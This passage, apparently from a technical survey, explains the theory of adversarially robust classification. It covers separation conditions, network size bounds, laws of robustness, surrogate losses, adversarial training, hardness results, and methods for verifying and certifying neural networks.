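- Suppose that they are at most 2r apart. Take the closest points of the two hulls, and let z be their midpoint. Then z = p + v, where p is a weighted average of positive inputs and v has length at most r. So z is also a weighted average of the points xᵢ + v, all of which the adversary can reach from positive inputs. A robust linear classifier labels these points positive, and hence also z, because a half-space contains all averages of its points. The same argument for the negative inputs makes z negative, which is a contradiction.
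- Suppose that they are more than 2r apart. If we expand each hull by r, the results are closed, bounded, convex and disjoint, so some hyperplane separates them strictly.

This is the separation theorem with hulls in place of inputs. In the example of 0, 1 and 2, the hull of the negatives is the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the positive input, so the distance is zero. The conditions on w and b are convex, so a suitable pair is also easy to find when one exists.

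With more than two classes, a linear classifier gives each label k a score wₖ·x + bₖ and predicts the label with the highest score. The adversary needs only one wrong label to match or beat the true label y, so the test is whether (w_y − wₖ)·x + b_y − bₖ exceeds r‖w_y − wₖ‖∗ for every wrong label k.

### Networks with zero robust loss on N given points

A ReLU network passes the input through a series of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The width is the number of units in the largest hidden layer, and the parameters are the weights and constants.

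If s > 2r, a large enough network can always classify N given points robustly. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) proves that for Euclidean balls, a width of n + 6 is enough if the network is deep enough. For CIFAR-10 images, where n = 3,072, that is 3,078 units per layer.

Kim and colleagues ask how many parameters are needed. The answer depends on the ratio ρ = 2r/s, which is close to 0 when the balls are tiny compared with the gaps between classes and close to 1 when they almost touch. For open Euclidean balls, and leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a term of order n for the input layer, they find that the following numbers of parameters are enough for any dataset:

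| Ratio ρ = 2r/s | Parameters | Result on the N points |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√n) | √N | zero robust loss |
| from 1/(5N√n) to 1/(5√n) | N · n^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) | wrong on an arbitrarily small part of some balls |
| above 1/(5√n) | N · n² · ρ⁴ | zero robust loss |

Fitting N arbitrary labels without an adversary takes about √N parameters, so robustness requires no extra parameters in the first row. But that row covers a very small range of ratios. For CIFAR-10, where N = 50,000 and n = 3,072, the range ends at about 7 × 10^(−8), and the second row's range ends at 0.0036.

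The second row does not guarantee zero robust loss, because its error is the probability that a random point in the ball is mislabeled, and an adversary can choose a mislabeled point. The error arises because the construction divides space into cells, and a ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump at a cell boundary. Discontinuous units remove the error with the same number of parameters. According to Kim and colleagues, the construction of Egosi and colleagues achieves zero robust loss in this range using only ReLU units and about N parameters.

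The growth in the third row comes from projection. A network can save parameters by first projecting the data onto a smaller number of dimensions, k. A suitable projection shrinks the distances between inputs to about √(k/n) of their original size, but the radius of the balls stays the same. The projected balls stay disjoint only if ρ is below roughly √(k/n), so k must be at least about ρ²n.

No cleverer first layer can do much better. Kim and colleagues prove that some dataset forces the first hidden layer to have at least ρ² · min(N − 1, n) units. For N = n + 1, the dataset consists of the origin, labelled negative, and the n points e₁, …, eₙ, labelled positive, where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The proof has four steps:

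1. The separation is 1, so r = ρ/2. A first layer with k units sees an input x only through Wx, where W is its k-by-n weight matrix. If Wx = Wx′, the network gives x and x′ the same output.
2. The adversary can move eⱼ to any x within r of it, and the origin to any x′ within r of it. The differences x − x′ fill the open ball of radius 2r = ρ around eⱼ. None of them may lie in the null space of W, the set of vectors that W maps to zero, so this null space is at least ρ away from every eⱼ.
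3. The null space has dimension at least n − k. If we project e₁, …, eₙ onto it, the squared lengths of the projections add up to its dimension, so at least one of them is (n − k)/n or more. By Pythagoras, that eⱼ lies within √(k/n) of the null space.
4. Hence ρ ≤ √(k/n), which means k ≥ ρ²n.

At ρ = 0.5 and n = 3,072 this requires 768 units, or about 2.4 million first-layer weights. This is far below the table's upper bound of about 30 billion parameters for N = 50,000. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that about N · n parameters, here 150 million, are enough when ρ is below 1/2, for both Euclidean and ℓ∞ balls. But this figure includes only nonzero weights, whereas Kim and colleagues count every entry of each weight matrix.

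A single hyperplane separates the classes in this dataset, because the coordinates of each positive input add up to 1 and those of the origin add up to 0. But the convex hull of the positives comes within 1/√n of the origin. A linear classifier is therefore robust only up to about ρ = 1/√n, or 0.018 for n = 3,072, although the inputs are a distance of 1 apart.

Kim and colleagues use the VC dimension for a second lower bound, which matters when ρ is close to 1. Let c be a vector of k signs, and label c positive and −c negative. These two points are 2√k apart. If ρ is at least √(1 − 1/k), the balls around c and −c have radius at least √(k − 1), so each of e₁, …, eₖ lies within or on the edge of one of them, depending on its sign in c. By continuity, a network that is robust on c and −c must give each eⱼ the label of that ball. Since we can choose the signs freely, networks that can robustly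 fit any two points can label these k points in every possible way. Repeating this with N/2 pairs placed far apart gives kN/2 such points. The VC dimension of networks with P parameters is at most of order P², so P must be at least of order √(kN), or √(N/(1 − ρ²)) in terms of ρ.

The width bound also holds in the ℓ∞ norm, because the example dataset has separation 1 in that norm too and an ℓ∞ ball contains the Euclidean ball of the same radius. For ratios above 1/2, Kim and colleagues prove a stronger ℓ∞ bound of min(N − 1, n) units. At a radius of 8/255, the measured separations give a ratio of about 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and two thirds for SVHN. So some dataset with the size and ratio of CIFAR-10 needs at least 270 units in the first layer, and some dataset with the size and ratio of SVHN needs at least 3,072. The theorem does not show that CIFAR-10 or SVHN itself needs that many.

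Egosi and colleagues also study networks narrower than the input. They show that at a fixed width k, the ratio r/s achievable for every dataset shrinks like N^(−2/k) as N grows, so the width must grow like log N to keep the ratio from shrinking. The constants are too large for this lower bound on width to matter in practice, because with N = 50,000 it excludes only widths of 1 and 2.

### Networks with low robust risk on a whole distribution

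Li and colleagues also ask how large a network must be to have low robust risk on an entire distribution. If we assume only that the two classes are at least s apart, even zero ordinary risk can require a number of parameters exponential in n. Because this difficulty is not specific to robustness, they add the assumption that a hyperplane separates the classes. A linear classifier with n + 1 parameters then has zero ordinary risk.

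The main theorem shows that robust classification can still be hard even when the classes are linearly separable and at least s apart. For Euclidean and ℓ∞ balls whose radius is any fixed fraction of s/2, there are such classes on which every ReLU network with fewer than about (1/s)^((n−1)/6) parameters has robust risk above a fixed positive constant. The theorem extends to any family of models whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

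The proof places a grid of points, spaced at least s apart, on the hyperplane where the last coordinate is 1/2 inside the cube of side 1. It nudges each point slightly above or below the hyperplane and labels it positive if it is above and negative if it is below. The hyperplane separates the classes, and different points are still at least s apart. But the nudge is smaller than r, so the adversary can push every input back to its original grid point, where its position no longer shows which way it was nudged. A robust classifier must therefore give each grid point the same label as the input nudged from it. Since the nudges can follow any pattern, a type of network that can robustly classify the points for every pattern must be able to label the grid in every possible way.

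A counting argument gives a lower bound on the size of the network. With 10 grid values per coordinate and n = 11, there are 10^10 grid points and 2^(10^10) patterns. A network with P parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^(32P) functions, so P must be at least 10^10/32, or about 300 million. Each additional dimension multiplies this bound by 10. If the network may fail on 10% of the grid points, each function can fit at most 2^(0.47 × 10^10) patterns, so P must still be at least about 170 million. Li and colleagues use the VC dimension instead of counting bits, so their theorem also covers parameters of unlimited precision.

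The theorem is consistent with the exact test for linear classifiers because the classes are linearly separable, but their convex hulls are only about two nudges apart. If the hulls were more than 2r apart, a linear classifier would have zero robust risk, and n + 1 parameters would be enough.

Every distribution with separated classes has a robust network of some size. Li and colleagues approximate a version of the classifier that compares distances to the two classes, using a network with a number of parameters exponential in n. For data on a smooth surface of dimension k, much smaller than n, they show that a number roughly exponential in k log n is enough, but in the worst case it must still grow exponentially with k.

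The milder bound assumes that the adversary stays on the surface, but an attacker who changes pixels freely can leave it. This doesn't matter for a flat surface and Euclidean balls, because the network can first project the input onto the surface, which never increases distances. The bound is also very large for real datasets. MNIST has an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 10. With its measured ℓ∞ separation of 0.737, a radius of 0.1 and all hidden constants set to 1, the upper bound is above 10^130 parameters, while the corresponding lower bound is less than one parameter.

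### What the worst cases leave open for images

Li and colleagues conjecture that trained networks have low robust accuracy on new images because practical models have limited expressive power. Their theorem does not establish this, because it shows that some distribution needs a huge network, not that photographs do. For n = 3,072 and the separation measured in CIFAR-10, the formula gives about 10^345 parameters. But the corresponding grid has about 10^1849 points, each with an arbitrary label that the adversary can hide completely, so no feasible sample would reveal more than a tiny fraction of the labels.

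Photographs differ from this grid because people can usually still name the object after a change of 8/255 per pixel, so the altered image contains enough information to recover the label. This suggests that the right classifier follows a rule and is not just a table of cells, although nobody has proved how large a network that rule needs. Li and colleagues warn that real datasets may have structure that their bound doesn't account for, since it assumes only that the classes are separated.

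*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a positive result under stronger assumptions. If the classes are well separated, the data are of high quality, the radius is small and the function to be learned is smooth enough, some networks have robust training error close to zero and good robust accuracy on new inputs. These networks need only slightly more parameters than there are examples. The proof constructs them using knowledge of the distribution, so it does not show that training would find them. No one has shown that photographs satisfy the smoothness condition. The two theorems are compatible because the grid's labels change arbitrarily from one cell to the next.

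For image networks, neither a large separation nor a large parameter count is enough to show whether the class contains a zero-risk classifier. On a finite dataset, we can prove that the class contains a classifier with zero robust loss by finding its parameters and verifying the loss, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such classifier exists.

### Laws of robustness and the assumption of noise

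Another group of theorems, known as laws of robustness, links the size of a model to its smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider functions that predict a label between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. If a function from a class with P parameters fits N examples with a mean squared error at least ε below σ², then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

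(ε/σ) · √(Nn/P),

up to logarithmic factors. A function with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 therefore needs about Nn parameters, n times as many as fitting the labels alone would usually take.

The theorem requires parameters of at most polynomial size and inputs drawn from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that every smooth function is close to its average on almost all inputs, as happens on a high-dimensional sphere. To see the idea of the proof, suppose the labels are coin tosses. A function with Lipschitz constant L is then so nearly constant that it fits all N labels with probability at most about e^(−Nn/L²). A class with P parameters behaves like a collection of about e^P functions, so P must be at least about Nn/L² for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels.

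In a robustly realizable problem, however, the input determines the label, so σ² = 0. Training error cannot fall below zero, so the law does not apply. Bubeck and Sellke say they need noise because the class could otherwise contain a smooth classifier with perfect accuracy. For example, if each class is a cluster and the two clusters are far apart, a linear score clipped to [−1, 1] fits any number of examples with a fixed Lipschitz constant. With n = 3,072, this score has 3,073 parameters regardless of N.

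Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless estimate from their law that good robust models for ImageNet would need at least 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, compared with 10^8 to 10^9 in the robust models of the time. To get this figure, they treat difficult images as noise and guess the effective dimension of the data. They call the discussion highly speculative, and the estimate is not a lower bound on the size of a zero-risk classifier.

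Later versions relax other assumptions but still assume noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) includes a bound without isoperimetry, in which the Lipschitz constant grows like N^(1/n). For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, this factor is 1.004. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, with a bound weaker by one logarithmic factor. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network bends along hyperplanes, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so a smooth function has only gentle bends whatever the network's weights. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to inputs with heavier tails.

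More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to robust error on new inputs. If a function has Lipschitz constant L and mean squared training error T, they show, its robust squared error on the population exceeds that on the sample by at least

σ² − (√T + Lr)².

This bound can be positive when a smooth function fits noisy labels too closely. When σ² = 0, the bound is never positive, so it does not imply a gap in the realizable case.

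The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, since multiplying the score by 10 also multiplies the constant by 10 but changes no labels. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (*The Price of Robustness*, 2026) instead use "class stability", the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. They prove that, under isoperimetry, a classifier whose training error is clearly below the lowest risk in its class can have high stability only if the class has about Nn parameters. They assume that this lowest risk is above zero, either because the labels are noisy or because the class does not contain the right function. If the class contains a zero-risk classifier, the training error cannot be below the lowest risk, so the theorem does not apply.

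Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. Stability rose with width and then levelled off. This supports a link between size and average distance, but the fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so they were far from zero risk. Robust risk can also be high even when the average distance is large. If half the inputs lie 0.01 from the boundary and the other half lie 1 from it, the stability is about 0.5, but the robust risk at r = 0.02 is at least 1/2.

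Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness, even where a law applies. Peter cites a 2023 result by Simone Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, which train only the last layer on top of fixed random units. In the setting they studied, these models remain sensitive to small input changes however many parameters they have.

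## Fitting a classifier with zero robust training loss and verifying it

Recall that robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) fits the sample as well as the hypothesis class allows:

ĥ minimizes R̂(h) over all h in H.

If some member of the class has zero robust loss on the sample, RERM must return such a member. That classifier must correctly label every point in the ball around each example, so even a small sample imposes infinitely many constraints. For linear classifiers these reduce to one inequality per example, which a computer can solve exactly. For neural networks no efficient method is known, so in practice we train a candidate and then try to verify it. Zero robust training loss doesn't guarantee low robust risk on new inputs, which also depends on the number of examples.

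### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier has zero robust loss on a sample when its margin, measured in the adversary's norm, exceeds r. Multiplying w and b by a positive number changes no labels, so we can scale them until the smallest value of y(w·x + b) on the sample is 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm, and we can maximize it by solving a convex problem:

minimize ‖w‖∗ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i.

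If no w and b satisfy the constraints, no linear classifier has zero robust loss at any radius. Otherwise, for closed balls, a linear classifier with zero robust loss exists exactly when r is below the largest margin, and the solution is one such classifier.

For an ℓ∞ adversary, whose dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, this is a linear program. In the earlier example with a negative input at (0, 0) and a positive input at (2, 1), the solution is w = (1, 0) and b = −1, so a linear classifier can reach zero robust loss at every radius below 1. Adding a negative input at (1.5, −0.5) changes the solution to w = (0.4, 1.2) and b = −1 and reduces the largest margin to 1/1.6 = 0.625. The separation is now 1.5, so at radii between 0.625 and 0.75 some function has zero robust loss but no linear classifier does.

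Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) is much harder when no classifier in the class has zero robust training loss. Even without an adversary, finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

### Adversarial training

For a network, no simple formula gives the worst point of a ball. Adversarial training searches for a bad point instead, using a smooth loss such as cross-entropy:

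1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example (x, y), choose a random starting point z in the ball around x.
3. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel of z, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If z has left the ball, move it back to the edge. Repeat this several times.
4. Compute the loss at the final points, using the original labels, and adjust the network's weights to lower it.
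5. Return to step 1 with a new batch.

The search in steps 2 and 3 is called projected gradient descent (PGD). With ten search steps, each weight update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

This procedure only approximates RERM. The search can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a misclassified point elsewhere in the ball. The update corrects the network at the points found but may create errors at others. The loss is also nonconvex in the weights, so training can stall even if the class contains a network with zero robust loss.

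With three or more classes, even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss an error. Suppose the network gives the correct label probability 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each at one point of the ball. At another point, it gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55. Cross-entropy is higher at the first point (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second is misclassified. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues that the attacker should therefore look for misclassified points while the learner lowers the smooth loss.

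### Why a surrogate loss works when zero is possible

The robust loss is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives training no direction. Training therefore lowers a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. For two classes, write the labels as 1 and −1, and let the classifier answer "positive" when its score f(x) is above zero. A surrogate φ is a continuous function that never increases, tends to zero as its argument grows, and is positive at 0. One example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t), with φ(0) = 1. Another is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−t)), with φ(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The adversarial surrogate risk is

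R_φ(f) = the expected value of sup φ(y·f(z)) over z in U(x),

where sup means the least upper bound. For every score f and every distribution,

R(f) ≤ R_φ(f) / φ(0).

To prove this, take an example (x, y) with robust loss 1. Then f mislabels some z in U(x), so y·f(z) ≤ 0. Since φ never increases, φ(y·f(z)) ≥ φ(0), and the surrogate loss is at least φ(0). If the robust loss is 0, the surrogate loss is at least 0. In both cases the surrogate loss is at least φ(0) times the robust loss, and averaging over examples gives the inequality.

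It follows that driving the surrogate risk to zero also drives the robust risk to zero. This is possible whenever the separation s is strictly above 2r, because the score built earlier from the distances to the two classes then satisfies y·f(z) ≥ s/(2r) − 1 > 0 throughout every ball. Multiplying the score by k makes the surrogate risk at most φ(k(s/(2r) − 1)), which tends to zero as k grows. In the four-point example with s = 0.6 and r = 0.2, the bound on y·f(z) is 0.5, so doubling the score makes the hinge risk exactly zero. With the logistic loss and k = 20, the surrogate risk is at most about 0.000045.

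Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves the result whenever the lowest robust risk over all functions is zero, which includes some cases where s is exactly 2r. A short argument also covers those cases. If h has zero robust risk, then a score equal to k where h is positive and −k where it is negative has surrogate risk φ(k), which again tends to zero as k grows.

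On a sample of m examples, the empirical robust risk is a multiple of 1/m. If the average surrogate loss is below φ(0)/m, the empirical robust risk is below 1/m and must be zero. For 50,000 images and the logistic loss, this threshold is about 0.000014. This average must use the highest loss in each ball, but PGD may find a lower one, so an average below the threshold in a training log does not prove that the empirical robust risk is zero.

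### Why convex surrogates can fail otherwise

When the lowest robust risk is above zero, a classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk and still have a high robust risk. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives an example based on earlier work. The inputs are uniform in a ball of radius 1, a coin toss decides each label, and r = 2, so the adversary can move any input to any other. The lowest robust risk is 1/2, which a constant classifier achieves. Suppose instead that f is 0.001 at the centre of the ball and −0.001 everywhere else. The adversary can move any input to a point where f has the wrong sign, so the robust risk of f is 1. Yet its logistic surrogate risk is 0.6936, close to the lowest possible value of 0.6931.

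The same thing happens with every convex φ. When both labels are equally likely, a score of a has expected loss ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a), which is at least φ(0) because φ is convex. Scores close to zero are therefore nearly optimal, although tiny changes in them can reverse the predicted label. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a surrogate works for every distribution if and only if ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a) < φ(0) for some a. The ρ-margin loss meets this condition. It equals 1 for scores on the wrong side of zero, falls linearly to 0 at ρ, and stays there. Because the loss is constant on the wrong side, a badly misclassified example provides no gradient for training.

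*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reaches a similar negative conclusion for convex losses within most hypothesis classes used in practice. These results concern guarantees that must hold for every distribution, but many distributions cause no difficulty. *Adversarial consistency and the uniqueness of the adversarial bayes classifier* (Frank, 2025) shows that, for data with a probability density, typical convex losses work exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. For two one-dimensional Gaussian classes with equal variance, this holds when r is less than half the distance between the means.

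### When no efficient algorithm exists

In some problems, a learner could identify a robust classifier from few examples, but only with an infeasible amount of computation. One such problem uses a class F of functions on bit strings that no efficient algorithm can learn, even without an adversary. For an unknown f in F, each example is built by drawing a string x, writing each of its bits three times, and appending f(x) as a final bit. The label is f(x), and the adversary may flip one bit of the example.

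A classifier that copies the final bit has zero ordinary risk, but its robust risk is 1. There is also a robust classifier, which ignores the final bit, takes the majority of each group of three bits and applies f to the result. If each function in F has a 128-bit description, about 9,300 examples are enough for RERM to reach a robust risk of at most 1% with 99% probability. But implementing RERM by direct search could require checking up to 2^128 functions.

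An efficient robust learner would give us an efficient learner for F, contradicting our choice of F. We could encode ordinary examples of f as above and run the robust learner on them to obtain a classifier h. To predict f(x) for a new x, we would triple its bits, append a 0 and apply h. The adversary can always set the final bit to 0, so the error rate of this prediction is at most the robust risk of h.

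*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* also needs only the assumption that some class is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. Earlier results used other assumptions or restrictions:

- Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, and separately Akshay Degwekar and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, relied on cryptographic assumptions.
- In another paper, Bubeck and colleagues proved a bound for statistical query algorithms, which see only estimated averages over the distribution and never individual examples.
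- Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for classifiers given by the sign of a quadratic polynomial, no efficient algorithm can always find a robust member of the class when one exists. They assumed that NP ≠ RP, meaning that randomized algorithms cannot efficiently solve every problem in NP.

All these results concern constructed worst cases and don't show that image classification is one of them.

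In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) ask the more basic question of whether any computer program can do the learning, however long it takes. An example shows why even evaluating the robust loss can be impossible. Let input i stand for the i-th computer program, and let the adversary move i to any pair (i, t) with t = 1, 2, 3, and so on. A classifier labels (i, t) positive if program i halts at exactly step t, and labels everything else negative. We can compute its label for any pair (i, t) by running program i for t steps. But on input i with a negative label, its robust loss is 1 exactly when program i eventually halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

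Gourdeau and colleagues prove that some classes have a computable ordinary learner and a robust learner, but no learner that is both computable and robust. Being able to compute the robust loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for computable robust learning. If a program can list the class and compute the loss, it can test members until it finds one with zero robust loss on the sample. This search never stops if no such member exists, and for some classes no program can carry out robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) on every sample. These obstacles arise only with infinite sets. For digital images and finite-precision networks, an exhaustive search would eventually finish, so running time is the only obstacle.

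### Attacks and certificates

After training, attacks give a lower bound on the network's empirical robust risk, and certificates give an upper bound. A successful attack finds a point in the ball around an example that the network misclassifies, which proves that the robust loss on that example is 1. A certificate proves that the network classifies every point in the ball correctly, so the loss is 0. If attacks succeed on 30 of 1,000 examples and a verifier certifies 940, the empirical robust risk is between 3% and 6%. Proving that the risk is zero requires the verifier to certify all 1,000 examples.

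A failed attack proves nothing, however long it runs. Take a positive input at 0.8 with r = 0.2, and a network with score

f(z) = 1 − 50·max(0, z − 0.97).

The score is negative for z above 0.99, so the robust loss is 1. But the score is constant below 0.97, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. A random starting point lies above 0.97 only 7.5% of the time, so ten random starts all miss the error with probability 46%. Using several different attacks reduces this risk. AutoAttack, a common test suite that Robey uses for comparison, combines four attacks with 100 iterations and five restarts, but even if all four fail to find an error, that does not certify robustness.

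Without access to the weights, a verifier can check the label of the original input with one query, but *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* shows that for some simple classes no finite number of queries can certify robustness. For instance, if the classifier may be wrong on an arbitrarily short interval, that interval can always lie between the queried points.

### Bounds for a two-unit network

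With access to the weights, a verifier can calculate bounds on the score over the whole ball. Consider a network with two ReLU units,

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.5,

whose hidden weights come from an example in Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The input (1, 0) has a positive label and a score of 1.5. An ℓ∞ adversary may change each coordinate by up to r.

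Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn. At r = 0.3:

1. The inputs satisfy 0.7 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.3 and −0.3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.3.
2. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore lie between 0.4 and 1.6.
3. These values are positive, so the ReLU units leave them unchanged.
4. The score is at least 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is positive, so the robust loss is 0.

At r = 0.6, the sums in step 2 range from −0.2 to 2.2. The ReLU units raise the lower limit to 0, which gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the score, so the method gives no certificate. The method treats the two units as independent, although x₁ + x₂ is lowest when x₂ = −0.6 and x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₂ = 0.6.

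Linear bound propagation avoids this loss by keeping each bound as a function of the inputs. Since max(0, p) ≥ p for every p,

f(x) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − 0.5.

The variable x₂ cancels, and at r = 0.6 the score is at least 2 · 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.

| Radius | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1, at the point (0.2, 0) |

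Linear bounds are not always exact. If a unit has a negative output weight, the verifier needs an upper bound on max(0, p). For p between −1 and 1, the best linear upper bound rises from 0 to 1, so it equals 0.5 at p = 0, where the true value is 0. Such errors add up across units and layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the precision lost by replacing linear bounds with interval bounds for some hidden units. The final bounds changed by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and up to about 790 in a six-layer one.

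Developers can also train on these bounds directly. If L is a proven lower bound on y·f(z) over the ball, then φ(L) is at least the highest surrogate loss in the ball. If φ(L) averages less than φ(0)/m over the training set, this proves that the robust training loss is zero, which cannot be proved from the losses PGD finds.

### Exact verification

An exact verifier divides the problem into cases according to which ReLU units are active. In each case the score is a linear function of the input, so linear programming finds its minimum. In the two-unit network at r = 0.6, the units can't both be inactive, because that would require x₁ ≤ 0. In the other three cases the minimum score is 0.3, so the network is robust. If N units can switch state, there can be 2^N cases.

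Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the 2017 Reluplex paper with the proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A short construction shows why it is hard. The 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of m clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. Represent each variable by a number xᵢ between 0 and 1 and its negation by 1 − xᵢ, and define

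f(x) = Σ min(1, sum of the clause's three terms) − Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ),

with the first sum over clauses and the second over variables. A small ReLU network can compute f, because min(1, t) = 1 − max(0, 1 − t). The value of f never exceeds m, and it equals m only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true term. Let the classifier answer "positive" when f(x) ≥ m. Now take the input with every coordinate equal to 1/2, a negative label and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/2. Its robust loss is 1 exactly when the clauses have a solution.

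In practice, exact verifiers use branch and bound. They calculate a linear bound for the whole ball. If it is inconclusive, they split the problem into two cases, one with a chosen unit active and one with it inactive, and bound each case. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) also searches for low-scoring points, so that the true minimum lies between the lowest score found and the proven lower bound. It continues until these two values nearly meet or the answer is clear. A verifier that stops early returns "unknown", which leaves robustness undecided.

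### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers by certifying a different classifier. Given a network h, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input and returns the label that h gives most often. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if this label has probability p > 1/2 at x, then g gives the same label to every point at ℓ₂ distance less than

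σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see why, consider the region where h gives that label. Among all regions with probability p under the noise, a half-space loses the most probability when the input moves by a distance t. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as t < σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 0.58.

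The certificate applies to g, not to the original network h, and we must still check that the prediction is correct. We also have to estimate p by sampling, so there is a small probability that the certificate is wrong. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25. To certify 50,000 training images with a total error probability of at most 1%, we can allow each image an error probability of 2 × 10^(−7).

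Large ℓ∞ balls are difficult for this method. For images with 3,072 values, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 are at an ℓ₂ distance of 1.74 from its centre. Covering the ball with σ = 1 requires p of about 0.96, and noise at that σ hides much of the image.

### How large a network can be verified

Linear bound propagation scales to networks with millions of neurons, according to Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. Its bounds become looser at larger radii because more units can switch state. Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds for ℓ₂ balls, but it is too slow above about 10,000 neurons. Chiu and colleagues combine ideas from both methods. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they improve the share of images verified under ℓ₂ attacks by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

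Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the test networks, which competing teams and other researchers proposed. They include:

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet | 138 million |
| Small vision transformers, for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 |

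Teams tried to verify networks of these sizes but did not necessarily succeed on every image. Some of the VGG-16 tasks let the adversary change only one pixel. The transformer test uses small networks because transformers are hard to verify. Those networks classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly, and the test radius is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin reported a complete proof of a property of the large CIFAR-100 network from the 2024 competition, after dividing its weights between two graphics processors.

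A certificate also depends on the verifier being correct. The 2025 competition gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. One of the tools, SobolBox, could rely on sampling instead of a proof to report that a property holds.

The time needed to verify zero robust training loss depends on the number of training images as well as the size of the network. The transformer test allows 100 seconds per image. At that limit, checking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images one after another could take 58 days, and a single "unknown" result would leave the claim of zero loss unproved.

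## How many examples are needed for low robust risk on new inputs

A certificate for every training image proves zero robust loss only on those images. To assess the classifier's robust risk on new inputs, we can test the finished classifier on fresh data or use a theorem that bounds the risk in terms of the number of training examples.

### What a test set shows

If a classifier has robust risk above ε, the probability that it has zero robust loss on all of m independent test inputs is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). So if a verifier certifies every test input, we can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

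R(h) ≤ ln(1/δ) / m.

For 10,000 test inputs and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.0003. It shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. A classifier with a robust risk of 0.0001 passes this test 37% of the time. Showing that the risk is below one in a million takes about three million inputs.

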